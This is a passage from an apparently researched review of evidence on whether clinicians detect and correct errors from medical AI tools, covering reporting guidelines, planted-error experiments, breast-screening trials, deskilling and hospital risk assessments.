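Strong and colleagues reviewed 140 papers, in which researchers mostly discussed accountability as a principle. In thirteen, the researchers held that the clinician remains responsible. That may be right, but stating it doesn't test whether anyone could reconstruct how an error happened. In six, the researchers proposed practical measures for accountability or traceability, such as documenting when and how AI had influenced a decision.

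El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026) looked directly for such tests in their nursing review, *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work*. It covered 28 reports published up to 10 September 2026, many of them about agentic AI, which is software that carries out several steps towards a goal. They found no study that compared ways of assigning accountability, and none that evaluated how an organisation responded to an AI error or put things right for the person affected.

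Only four of the 28 reports evaluated a system with patients in a live or prospectively assessed clinical workflow. In one, an automated voice system made 1,606 calls to people preparing for medical procedures, and a registered nurse had to review and attest every call. The researchers reported technical failures and estimated the nurses' time. El Arab and colleagues point out that a required signature documents a checkpoint but doesn't show that the reviewer had enough information, time or authority to control the risk.

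Another of the four was a randomised trial of an AI receptionist with 2,185 outpatients. The system passed a conversation to a nurse when it detected its own uncertainty. Researchers later identified 40 responses that were uncertain or potentially harmful, six of which the system had failed to flag. This is a useful safety result, but it measures how well the software flags problems, not the nurse's judgement. If nurses look only at flagged responses, their skill cannot affect the six that the system missed.

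Human review also takes time, and the nursing studies rarely measured all of it. In a trial of software that interviewed patients before they saw a specialist, the consultation took 3.14 minutes instead of 4.41. But patients had first spent an average of 3.51 minutes with the software, and the specialists had to read its reports. Nobody reported the total time, so the trial doesn't show that the software saved work overall.

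The nursing review has limits. Several reports came from the same research groups, and five concerned robots or theoretical simulations without nurses or patients. A hospital may also have a good incident procedure that a paper about its software doesn't mention. A review of nursing can't show what researchers have done in radiology, although Strong and colleagues describe much the same pattern across healthcare.

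### What frameworks and reporting guidelines ask for

*Evaluation Frameworks for Clinical AI* (López Medina, 2026) compared 46 published evaluation frameworks and checklists with UNESCO's ten ethical principles for AI. Human oversight had the lowest score, 24.4%, and awareness and education had the highest, 71.1%.

The 24.4% figure is probably a share of the possible points, not the share of frameworks that address oversight. A framework scored 0 if it did not address a principle, 1 if it addressed it indirectly and 2 if directly. Another of the reported scores, exactly 70%, can't be a share of 45 or 46 frameworks. The collection is also very mixed, and includes a guide to writing prompts and a study of sample sizes. Still, on this evidence, researchers who follow a typical framework will get little encouragement to test oversight.

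Reporting guidelines, which are checklists of what a paper should include, have more influence on individual studies. CONSORT-AI (2020) covers randomised trials of AI, and three of its items are relevant to oversight. *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI* (Ko, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the guideline's wording.

The item on human-AI interaction covers only the preparation of input data. Authors should say whether users interacted with the AI at this stage and how much expertise this took. The item applies to the person who takes the photograph or types the question, but not to the person who checks the answer. Under two other items, authors should explain how the AI's outputs contributed to decisions, and describe any analysis of performance errors or justify not having done one.

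CONSORT-AI leaves room for oversight outcomes but doesn't require them. A paper could comply with all of these CONSORT-AI items without counting how often doctors overrode the AI. It could say that nurses entered the data, that doctors saw the AI's advice before making the final decision, and that the team had planned no error analysis because the tool was low-risk. A careful author could also use the items on decision-making and error analysis to report exactly how doctors responded to wrong advice.

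Of these guidelines, DECIDE-AI (2022) comes closest to asking for oversight outcomes. It covers small, early studies of AI decision support in live care. *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?* reprints its checklist, which has 17 AI-specific items and ten general ones. The items include who the users were, how far they agreed with the system, how usable they found it, and what errors arose from the AI's recommendations, from malfunctions or from the users. Agreement has the same weakness as an override rate, though, unless researchers also report which outputs were wrong.

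Several later guidelines focus on the technology. STARD-AI (2025) covers diagnostic accuracy studies. TRIPOD-LLM, for studies that develop or evaluate language models, includes reporting items on tuning, prompts and outputs.

Authors often leave out even what the guidelines ask for. Ko and colleagues checked 74 reports of 73 randomised trials of generative AI, with 24,150 participants. Only 25 reports (33.8%) fully covered the item on human-AI interaction, and 27 (36.5%) fully covered the item on performance errors. The marking was strict, since a report had to answer every question under an item to count. In the earlier review by Han and colleagues, 12 of the 63 trials published since the start of 2021 cited CONSORT-AI.

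Early studies do no better in at least one field. *Artificial intelligence-driven decision support for patients with acute respiratory failure* covers six evaluations, which reported a median of 3.5 of DECIDE-AI's 17 AI-specific items. Two assessed how much clinicians and the system agreed. None reported whether any errors had occurred, so readers can't tell whether there were no errors or nobody checked for them.

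Ko and colleagues recommend a new extension of the guidelines for generative AI. They stress the omission of the hidden instructions given to the model, its settings and how users gain access to it. Those details would help other researchers repeat a trial, but an extension limited to them would not show how often a doctor corrected the model.

### Does team accuracy already capture oversight?

A sceptic could say that this matters little, because a study of clinicians using AI already includes the effects of oversight. The combined accuracy of doctor and AI rises when the doctor catches an error, and falls when the doctor misses one or rejects a correct output. Hospitals care about the final decisions, and combined accuracy measures how often those are right.

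This is a good argument when the patients, software and time pressure in the study match those in the hospital. The team's accuracy is then probably the most useful single number to have. The argument is weaker if any of those conditions change.

In the earlier example, two teams both reach 95.6% accuracy with a tool that is wrong 5% of the time. The first team catches half of the tool's errors and wrongly overrides 2% of its correct outputs, while the second catches 12% of the errors and overrides no correct outputs. If a software update raises the tool's error rate to 20% and the teams' detection and wrongful override rates stay the same, the first team's accuracy falls to 88.4% and the second's to 82.4%. The second team then makes 600 more wrong decisions than the first in 10,000 cases, a difference the original study did not reveal.

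An average can also hide changes in both directions. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* describes a live experiment in which 20 operators scanned the same five patients with an AI tool. Their biopsy recommendations were 69.8% accurate before they saw the AI's result and 69.2% accurate afterwards. The AI's own accuracy ranged from 40% to 100%, depending on which operator did the scan. The operators may have ignored the AI or, much more worryingly, they may have followed its good and bad advice in roughly equal measure.

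Rare but dangerous errors are especially hard to see in an average score. *Generative AI and Large Language Models in Rehabilitation* warns that a model with a good overall score may occasionally recommend something that could harm the patient, and advises documenting whether a human reviewer noticed the error before it reached the patient. In a study of 500 cases, missing one such error lowers accuracy by 0.2 percentage points.

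Studies of team performance usually aren't designed to answer these questions. *Artificial Intelligence in Endoscopic Ultrasonography for Gastrointestinal Subepithelial Lesions* covers tools that help doctors classify growths beneath the lining of the gut. The reader studies in that field mainly compared doctors' accuracy before and after AI assistance. None was designed to test whether a wrong recommendation could lead a doctor to change a correct reading.

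For language models, even the evidence on team performance is weak. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* cites a 2026 meta-analysis that gave highly imprecise pooled estimates of the effect of adding a language model to clinicians' work.

The researchers often already have the data they need. Strong and colleagues found 67 diagnostic studies that compared clinicians with and without AI, and 36 of these also reported how the AI performed alone. To calculate the AI's performance, the researchers must have known which of its outputs were wrong. If they also kept the clinicians' decisions for each case, they could count how many of those errors the clinicians corrected. One study might contain too few errors for a precise answer, but researchers could combine data from several similar studies.

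### Do manufacturers test oversight in private?

Manufacturers may have tested oversight without publishing the results. Their human-factors (usability) reports often stay confidential, and Abulibdeh and colleagues acknowledge that their count may miss such studies.

But the files might not fill the gap. Human-factors studies need not include any wrong AI outputs, and they usually have too few participants to measure a detection rate well. The users are also being tested, usually in simulated conditions, rather than working through a queue at the end of a shift.

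Confidential results would also be of limited use outside the company and the regulator. A hospital couldn't use them to decide how much checking a tool needs, and independent researchers couldn't look for weaknesses in the method behind them. Abulibdeh and colleagues make a similar point about patient outcomes, on which the FDA may hold information that clinicians and patients never see.

Manufacturers could settle the matter by publishing from these files how many wrong outputs the participants saw, how many they corrected, and how many correct outputs they rejected. For now, published evaluations rarely measure oversight, and nobody outside the companies and regulators knows how much unpublished testing exists.

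### Why the gap persists

A good tool rarely makes errors, so an ordinary study needs thousands of cases to measure how often clinicians catch them. Researchers can avoid this problem in experiments by planting errors, so rarity explains the lack of oversight data from routine care better than it explains the lack of experiments.

Abulibdeh and colleagues argue that money is another obstacle, because investors in AI start-ups reward regulatory clearance more than evidence of clinical benefit, and payers often cover cleared devices regardless of the outcome data. A trial takes time and money, may produce a disappointing result, and may end after the company has replaced the version being tested. The paper presents this as interpretation and does not measure how much each barrier matters.

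Cost explains the shortage of patient-outcome trials better than it explains the shortage of oversight studies. A trial large enough to detect a difference in deaths may have to follow thousands of patients for years. An oversight experiment with planted errors needs some clinicians, a few hundred archived cases and agreement on the right answers. Researchers already publish many reader studies of about that size.

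The US clearance route probably matters more. Nearly all AI devices reach the market through the 510(k) process, which does not require prospective testing with people (*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*). Of the devices in *FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence Medical Devices in Orthopaedic Surgery*, 22.8% had no reported clinical testing and relied on their similarity to an earlier device, while 8.6% had a reported formal clinical trial.

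When manufacturers compare a new device with an earlier one, gaps in the earlier device's testing can carry over. If the first manufacturer never measured how well clinicians catch its tool's errors, the second has no figure to match, and a third can then cite the second. The FDA could ask for this figure at any point, but so far it has not made a general request for it.

No regulator or journal routinely asks for a standard measure of oversight, so researchers choose their own endpoints. Accuracy is the obvious choice because reviewers are familiar with it and it is easy to compare with earlier papers. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritizing human-AI collaboration in healthcare*, write that much research treats clinicians as "simple verifiers", as if a person at the end of the process were certain to notice mistakes. Researchers who assume this have little reason to test it. Li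 and colleagues propose recording how often clinicians accept, edit and override AI outputs. This would be a start, but the rates also need to be broken down by whether the output was correct.

Sponsors may also have a commercial reason to avoid oversight studies. Industry sponsored 32 of the 34 trials that Abulibdeh and colleagues found. Doctors using a product may be more accurate and still miss 40% of its errors, but only the first finding helps to sell it. There is no direct evidence that companies avoid oversight studies for that reason.

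Much of accountability depends on the hospital rather than the product. For example, whether a patient hears about an error depends on the hospital's records, its incident process and the staff who run them. Manufacturers have little reason to cover these in their trials, and a hospital that handles an error well is under little pressure to publish a paper about it.

Journals could fill part of the gap in evidence on oversight with little effort. They could ask every study of clinicians using AI to report how often the final decision was right and how often it was wrong, separately for cases where the AI was right and cases where the AI was wrong.

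## What happened when oversight was tested

In experiments, clinicians who receive wrong AI outputs correct some of them and accept many others. Large breast-screening trials seem more reassuring, because screening found at least as many cancers when radiologists did less of the reading. But these trials measure whether patients are worse off when people check less, while the experiments measure how well people catch AI errors.

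### A heart-sound tool that got worse

Schlicker and colleagues designed their heart-sound experiment to imitate a tool that works well and then breaks. The 48 participants were 18 final-year medical students, 19 resident physicians and 11 more experienced doctors. Each classified 40 recordings as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI tool. The researchers told participants that the tool had been 96% accurate in validation, but they had edited its recommendations so that it was right in 90% of the first ten cases, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. In the last ten cases, they also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording as an extra sign of a malfunction.

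Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Every output in the last block was wrong and there were only two possible answers, so participants caught 58% of the errors, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

In the first block, the tool made one mistake in ten cases, so participants would have scored 90% by accepting everything. They averaged 1.9 mistakes, so they must have overridden between about 10% and 21% of the tool's correct outputs, depending on how many participants caught its error.

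The two criteria of success, beating the AI alone and doing no worse than unaided clinicians, give opposite verdicts on the same participants.

| Block | Tool's accuracy | Did participants beat the tool? | Did they match unaided performance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | No | No shortfall reported |
| 2 | 60% | Yes | No |
| 3 | 50% | Yes | No |
| 4 | 0% | Yes | No |

Patients would have been safer without the tool in block 2, but a hospital that compared its doctors only with the tool would have concluded that oversight began to work then.

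Half the participants saw the tool's recommendation before they heard the recording. The other half had to classify the recording before seeing the recommendation and could then revise their answer, a form of cognitive forcing. Classifying first made no difference overall, though the researchers had expected it to help. In the last block, the participants who had classified first did worse, at 52% against 65% for the others.

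Participants classified the sounds about as accurately throughout when they answered before seeing the tool's recommendation, so tiredness probably doesn't explain the decline. The tool was always wrong in the last block, so whenever participants changed an answer to match it, they replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Their confidence in their own judgement dropped sooner than their trust in the tool. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the advertised 96% accuracy led participants to doubt themselves instead of the AI, though they call this explanation exploratory.

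Only six participants (12.5%) mentioned afterwards, without prompting, that the tool had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes, 18 (37.5%) said they had noticed. In a hospital, doctors who corrected individual outputs without noticing the malfunction would have no reason to report it.

The experiment has several limits. Nearly half the participants had no professional experience, although the results were similar when the researchers took experience into account. Participants heard a recording and knew little about the patient beyond age group and sex. The tool failed far more completely than most real tools would, and anyone who noticed that it was always wrong could have scored 100% by reversing every recommendation. The blocks always came in the same order. The mismatched pictures appeared only in the last block, so the experiment cannot separate their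 effect from that of the tool's errors.

### Wrong advice from language models

A language model's fluent explanations might make its errors easier to spot or more convincing. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of them, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

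These physicians scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the physicians who received error-free recommendations. The difference was 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The difference in the accuracy of their top diagnosis was larger, at 18.3 points.

These averages probably understate the effect of a wrong recommendation. Three of the six cases contained no planted error for either group, so if the harm fell entirely on the other three, the effect in those cases was 28 points rather than 14. Some physicians may never have seen the errors, since NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT. However, every physician had access to AI advice, so the trial can't show whether those who received flawed advice did worse than they would have done without AI.

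Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) could make that comparison in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. They studied CORA, a language-model assistant for dermatology that shows the guideline and textbook passages behind its answers. Forty-six physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They first answered alone, then saw CORA's answer and its sources. After judging whether each source supported CORA's answer, they kept or changed their own. The researchers did not plant any of CORA's errors.

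Physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Thirty-seven physicians improved and only one got worse, which is a strong result for CORA. Readers can also use the published counts to calculate how physicians did when CORA was right and when it was wrong, which few studies report.

| Physicians' correct answers | When CORA was right (644 decisions) | When CORA was wrong (92 decisions) |
|---|---|---|
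| Before seeing CORA's answer | 73% | 52% |
| After seeing it | 90% | 34% |

When CORA was wrong, physicians ended with fewer correct answers than they had started with. They detected 34% of its errors, and their wrongful override rate was about 10%. CORA alone was right in 87.5% of the decisions, so the physicians would have done better by accepting every answer. Their review was a weak safeguard, although physicians using CORA still did far better than unaided physicians.

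CORA's citations strongly influenced which errors physicians caught. In 48 decisions, a physician started with the right answer and CORA gave a wrong one. Physicians who saw no support in the cited passages kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases, while those who thought at least one passage supported CORA's answer kept their own in only 8 of 23. A passage can discuss the right disease and drug without establishing the answer, and a physician reading quickly may mistake it for proof.

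These are small numbers, and the researchers did not vary the quality of the citations. A physician who was already wavering may have judged the sources more favorably. The study also had no group that reconsidered its answers without CORA, so some of the improvement may have come from reconsidering alone.

Physicians can also fail by ignoring good advice. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (*First, do NOHARM*, 2025) asked 101 US generalist physicians to write management plans for cases based on real requests for specialist advice. Each physician wrote some plans with conventional resources only, some with access to GPT-5.4, and some with any tool they liked. Plans improved when AI was available, but physicians left out many appropriate actions that the AI suggested. They also scored below many AI systems working alone. If they had added everything the AI recommended, their plans would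 have scored higher than both their original plans and the AI's own.

When physicians used the AI, they averaged only 1.8 exchanges with it per case, so they may have paid little attention to some of its advice. The scoring was also strict, often counting an action as missing if the physician had implied it without writing it down, so physicians may have considered some of the actions they appeared to neglect.

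### What the 2023 experiments had already found

Researchers knew about this problem before language models reached clinics. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes older experiments in which wrong prompts from computer-aided detection software made readers miss cancers they had found unaided. In another experiment it describes, people wrote all the advice, and the researchers labelled some of it as AI advice. Wrong advice reduced accuracy under either label, so some of what people call automation bias may be ordinary deference to advice.

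In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks, after seeing a rating that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggested ratings were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

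Experience helped, but the most experienced group still got more than half of those mammograms wrong. A wrong category on the scale may not change whether a woman returns for more tests, so radiologists would not necessarily miss that many cancers.

In the same year, Jabbour and colleagues tested an AI that made systematic errors in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. They gave 457 US clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. Clinicians' accuracy was 73% without AI and rose by 2.9 points with a standard model. With a deliberately biased model, accuracy fell 11.3 points below the level without AI. Showing clinicians which parts of the X-ray had influenced the biased model reduced the fall to 9.1 points, but that improvement could have been due to chance.

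Later work has made these findings harder to dismiss. Qazi's physicians had trained to be critical of ChatGPT and chose whether to consult it, whereas Dratsch's radiologists were shown the AI's answer whether they wanted it or not. Chanda and colleagues recorded physicians' first answers, so they could see when individuals gave up a correct judgement. Schlicker and colleagues added a tool whose reliability changed during use, which is closer to the fault hospital staff most need to notice.

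Later studies have also described the benefits more fairly. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals. Correct AI support made accurate decisions about ten times as likely (probably a comparison of odds), while incorrect support lowered accuracy below its starting level.

### Fewer human readings in breast screening

In the MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) trial, Swedish researchers tested what happens when people check mammograms less. They randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard screening, where two radiologists read every mammogram, or to AI-supported screening, where the AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for risk and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, one radiologist read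 the mammograms scoring 1 to 9 and two read those scoring 10.

*Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* notes that about 90% of the mammograms went to a single reader. That is roughly 1.1 readings per woman instead of 2, which agrees with the 44% reduction in reading work that Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports.

Screening can find more cancers just by finding harmless ones, so the trial's main endpoint was interval cancers. These are cancers diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, counted 82 interval cancers with AI support (1.55 per 1,000 women) and 93 without it (1.76 per 1,000).

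The trial's margin allowed for up to 20% more interval cancers with AI. The confidence interval ran from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the new arrangement met this limit, but the trial did not prove that it prevents interval cancers. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

MASAI is good evidence that most mammograms don't need a second human reader when the first has this AI's support. A radiologist still looked at every mammogram, so the trial doesn't show that the first reader is unnecessary. It also doesn't show how radiologists responded when the AI was wrong. They may have caught many of the cancers the AI scored low, or very few. But MASAI does offer reassurance that few studies of clinical AI can. If the radiologist and AI together had been missing cancers on a large scale, many of these would have appeared as interval cancers over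 the following two years, and they did not.

ScreenTrustCAD, another trial, comes closer to measuring what a radiologist adds. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that one radiologist plus AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists, and AI alone found 2% fewer. Both results met the trial's standard for being no worse than two radiologists. Adding a radiologist to the AI raised detection by about 6%. Human judgment may also have contributed to the AI-alone figure, because *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that mammograms flagged only by the AI still went to a consensus conference in one of the trial's arrangements.

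*AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026) reports a Spanish trial in which the mammograms of 31,301 women went through two strategies in parallel. In one, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other, the AI cleared low-risk mammograms without a human reader, and two radiologists read the rest with its help. The AI strategy cut radiologists' work by 63.6% and raised detection from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women.

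It also recalled more women for further tests. Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that the recall rate rose from 4.8% to 5.5%, too large an increase to meet the trial's non-inferiority standard. The rise in detection is also a net figure. The AI could have wrongly cleared some women with cancer whose mammograms nobody read, while radiologists using AI found a larger number of extra cancers in the mammograms they did read. The wrongly cleared women would be in the same position as the men the hypothetical prostate tool wrongly clears.

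The amount of human reading a screening programme can safely drop also depends on which readings it drops. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* modelled several arrangements on the same screening data. One would have reduced the reading work by 44% but missed one cancer that routine double reading found, while another would have reduced it by 37% and missed none.

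These results apply to a narrow task. Screening programmes look for the same thing in thousands of similar images, have a known detection rate and follow women up for years. A hospital can't assume that a second check can also be dropped when a language model is advising on a patient with several illnesses.

### A physician reviewing a chatbot's consultations

Google researchers have tested an oversight arrangement for that more open-ended work. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) describes g-AMIE, a version of the company's diagnostic chatbot AMIE that interviews patients by text but is not allowed to give individual medical advice. It prepares its findings, along with a proposed diagnosis and management plan, for a primary care physician, who later reviews them in an interface called the "clinician cockpit" and decides what to authorise.

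With g-AMIE, a physician makes each decision before the patient receives any advice, whereas with the insulin software UpDoc, the clinician sets limits in advance. The g-AMIE physician doesn't have to be present for the conversation, so one doctor could supervise many consultations.

In 60 simulated scenarios, the researchers compared g-AMIE with primary care physicians, and with nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who had to work under the same restriction and pass their conclusions to a supervising physician. g-AMIE took better histories and proposed better diagnoses and plans, and its supervised process also led to better decisions. The human groups don't normally practise under this restriction, so the comparison may understate their ability.

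The study shows that a physician can supervise a chatbot in this way with good results. It provides less evidence about how much the supervision contributes, because the evaluation centred on consultations that physicians had approved and didn't separate the quality of the chatbot's drafts from the effect of the physicians' corrections. The same judges could measure the two separately by scoring every draft before and after review, including some drafts with planted errors.

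Omissions would probably be the hardest errors for the reviewing physician to catch. A wrong dose is visible in the plan, but the physician will notice a question the chatbot failed to ask only by thinking of it. Wu and colleagues found that omissions accounted for more than 80% of the severe errors in AI systems' recommendations. A physician who reads a tidy summary hours later may therefore be checking the part of the work least likely to be wrong.

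### Explanations and uncertainty displays

Showing clinicians the AI's reasoning might help them catch more of its errors. Strong and colleagues found 53 studies on explanations or ways of communicating uncertainty. In 38 of them, these features helped clinicians understand the output or reach accurate diagnoses. In 22, some formats increased mental effort or led clinicians to rely on the AI too much. Some studies appear in both groups because the effects could differ by format.

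An explanation protects against AI errors only if it is less convincing when the AI is wrong, and often it isn't. Jabbour's image explanations did little to protect clinicians from a biased model. CORA's citations helped physicians accept good advice but also made some of its errors persuasive. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a study by Umerenkov and colleagues in which a language model's explanations made physicians more likely to agree with the diagnosis, even though they contained errors.

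The evidence is better for warnings about a particular case. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested one in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two physicians with AI training worked through six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations contained serious planted errors. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, and an accuracy rating and coloured traffic light for each recommendation. Each rating was the average of scores from three language models from different families.

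Physicians given these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The true benefit could be small, but the countermeasure worked against deliberately wrong advice in a randomised trial.

The researchers gave physicians the general accuracy figure and the traffic light together. The traffic light is the more plausible cause of the benefit because it changed from case to case. The accuracy figure may not have helped, and in the heart-sound experiment, a similar figure may have made participants trust a failing tool.

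Its success also depends on whether the three models detect the error. They may easily detect a mistake inserted by researchers rather than made by ChatGPT, but be less likely to detect one that language models tend to share. The traffic light could then show green beside a dangerous recommendation. A trial using errors the models made themselves would test this.

Wu and colleagues found something similar when AI systems reviewed each other's plans without a physician. Combining models from different companies worked better than having one company's models check themselves, presumably because their mistakes were less alike. But the results improved only if a strong model did the final review.

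### Training and judging first

Training is the easiest countermeasure for regulators to require, and the EU AI Act expects overseers to remain aware of automation bias. In Qazi's 2025 trial, physicians still followed wrong recommendations after twenty hours of training that included practice in critical evaluation. Untrained physicians might have done even worse, but all the physicians in the trial had taken the course, so its results can't show how much the training helped.

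The same problem affects the more positive evidence. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that language models seem to help physicians more in studies that include training. In one such trial, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, all 60 physicians had trained in AI, so it could test whether access to a language model helps trained physicians, but not whether the training helps. Researchers could test the training by randomly assigning who receives it, then giving everyone the same mix of right and wrong outputs.

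There is only weak evidence that clinicians catch more AI errors when they judge a case before seeing the AI's answer, although doing so gives them something to compare it with. It did not improve error detection in the heart-sound experiment. Chanda's physicians all recorded their own answer first, but they still abandoned a correct answer in 17 of the 48 cases where CORA contradicted it. *AI Consilium* also cites a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues, in which physicians did better with the AI than with conventional resources, whether it gave the first opinion or the second. They did not clearly outperform the AI alone in either order.

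A first judgement doesn't protect patients if the doctor abandons it too readily. Hospitals could involve another person when the doctor's first answer differs from the AI's. Screening programmes already do this when two readers disagree, though the London breast-screening study found that it led to more arbitration.

### Whether clinicians keep the skill to check

All these safeguards assume that the clinician could recognise the right answer without the AI. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) examined what happens to that ability after clinicians are exposed to AI. Four centres in Poland had introduced an AI tool that highlights possible polyps during colonoscopy. The researchers compared only procedures done without the tool, from before and after its introduction.

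Before the AI tool arrived, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients. Within months of its arrival, that rate had fallen to 22.4%, a decline large enough to matter to patients.

The study was observational, so other changes, such as different patients or busier doctors, may have contributed. Doctors used to highlights on the screen may also have kept their skill but searched less carefully when the tool was off. Repeating the study with centres that adopt AI at randomly chosen times would help separate these explanations.

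Patients may still be better off with AI-assisted colonoscopy when the tool is working, even if their doctors have become less observant. Strong and colleagues include colonoscopy among the fields where AI assistance has raised detection or saved time. The danger arises when the tool misses a case or stops working. If a hospital measures its doctors' error detection rate in the first month, that figure may no longer be accurate a year later.

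Schlicker and colleagues suggest that requiring clinicians to make their own assessment first may help them keep their skills, even though it didn't help them catch the tool's errors. Keeping skills might be a better reason for the requirement, but the assessment takes extra time and nobody has yet shown that it preserves skills. For now, the hospital's most direct protection against skill loss is to test doctors periodically without the AI.

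### How far laboratory results apply to practice

These experiments could exaggerate how often clinicians miss errors in real care. A doctor at the bedside can examine the patient, ask a colleague, order another test or wait a day, while Schlicker's participants had a short recording and Chanda's physicians were told not to look anything up. In a hospital, some mistakes that count as failures in an experiment would be caught before they did harm. Participants may also try less hard when no patient will suffer.

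Planted errors may also be harder to spot than real ones. Researchers often choose plausible mistakes because obvious ones would make a poor test, whereas a real tool produces some outputs so absurd that any doctor would reject them.

Other features of experiments probably make clinicians look better than they are. Participants don't have a queue of patients waiting and haven't just worked a night shift. They also see far more AI errors than they would in routine work, which gives them more reason to be suspicious. The AI was wrong in half the cases in the heart-sound experiment, half of those shown to the misled physicians in Qazi's experiment, and 30% of the main set of mammograms in Dratsch's.

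Chanda's study avoids some of these problems because CORA made its own mistakes, in 12.5% of decisions. Physicians caught only about a third of them, so the use of planted errors can't fully explain poor detection. However, these physicians were answering exam-style questions about patients they would never meet.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* provides some evidence from working clinics. In this randomised trial, some specialists received a chatbot's report before seeing the patient. The researchers then tried to distinguish these specialists' notes from those of colleagues who had no report, and did little better than chance. They take this as strong evidence that the doctors had not simply adopted the chatbot's content.

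The similarity between the notes is reassuring about wholesale copying, but it doesn't prove independent judgement, because a doctor who copied an accurate report could produce much the same note as one who had worked alone. The comparison also didn't analyse the incorrect reports separately, which are the ones that would show whether the doctors were checking.

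## How hospitals deploy tools without this evidence

A hospital buying an AI tool rarely knows how often its own clinicians would catch the tool's errors. It can still approve the tool on the condition that a clinician reviews every output. US hospitals increasingly test AI for accuracy and bias on their own patients, but a national survey of their practices includes no question about whether clinician review catches errors.

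### From purchase to approval

A hospital considering software that flags bleeding on head scans starts with the vendor's evidence, which is often limited. Abulibdeh and colleagues found peer-reviewed publications for only 12 of 1,357 FDA-authorised AI devices. Most of the studies were observational, with small groups of similar patients. A hospital with older patients or different scanners can't assume the vendor's accuracy figure applies to it.

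The hospital can then run the software on its own past scans, and on current ones in a silent trial. *Artificial Intelligence in Arthroplasty*, a review of AI in joint-replacement surgery, sets out a cautious sequence:

1. Define the task, what the model does and does not decide, and which clinician is responsible for the output.
2. Validate the model on outside data, including unfamiliar inputs, and compare it with a simple alternative.
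3. Run it silently alongside usual care on the hospital's own patients.
4. Let surgeons use it, with every result open to review and override, and escalate uncertain outputs.
5. Monitor it, with triggers set in advance for retraining, restricting or withdrawing it.

The surgeon's review becomes a safeguard at stage 4, but stages 2 and 3 test only the software. A tool could pass both stages, and the hospital would learn whether surgeons catch its errors only after they had started using it on patients.

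Hospitals usually record clinician review as a safeguard in the risk assessment. Assessors commonly list what could go wrong, rate each hazard by likelihood and severity, add safeguards, and then rate each hazard again. A missed bleed might be rated high risk at first, then medium once someone enters "a radiologist reviews every scan" as the safeguard. The committee that approves the purchase sees the lower rating, which depends on how many of the tool's misses radiologists will catch, but nobody has written down that number.

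Published governance frameworks may not prompt anyone to ask for that number. The preprint *Governance for safe and responsible AI in healthcare organisations* covers 77 frameworks for acute care. Most were hard to apply and lacked key principles or components, such as an oversight mechanism.

### What a wrong assumption can cost

Suppose the hospital will accept at most 10 dangerous errors reaching patients per 10,000 outputs, and its committee is considering three tools.

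| | Tool A | Tool B | Tool C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous errors per 10,000 outputs, before review | 60 | 60 | 4 |
| Share the committee assumes clinicians catch | 90% | 50% | 90% |
| Errors the committee expects to reach patients | 6 | 30 | Fewer than 1 |
| Share clinicians really catch | 40% | 90% | 25% |
| Errors that really reach patients | 36 | 6 | 3 |

The committee approves Tool A, and six times as many dangerous errors reach patients as it expected. It rejects Tool B, which would have met the limit.

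Tool C would meet the limit without any review. If each check takes a minute, clinicians spend 167 hours checking 10,000 outputs to stop one dangerous error. That could be worthwhile if the error would have killed someone, but the hospital can't compare the review with other uses of the time until it knows how few dangerous errors the review stops. The MASAI trial suggests that many second readings of mammograms also add little once the first reader has AI support.

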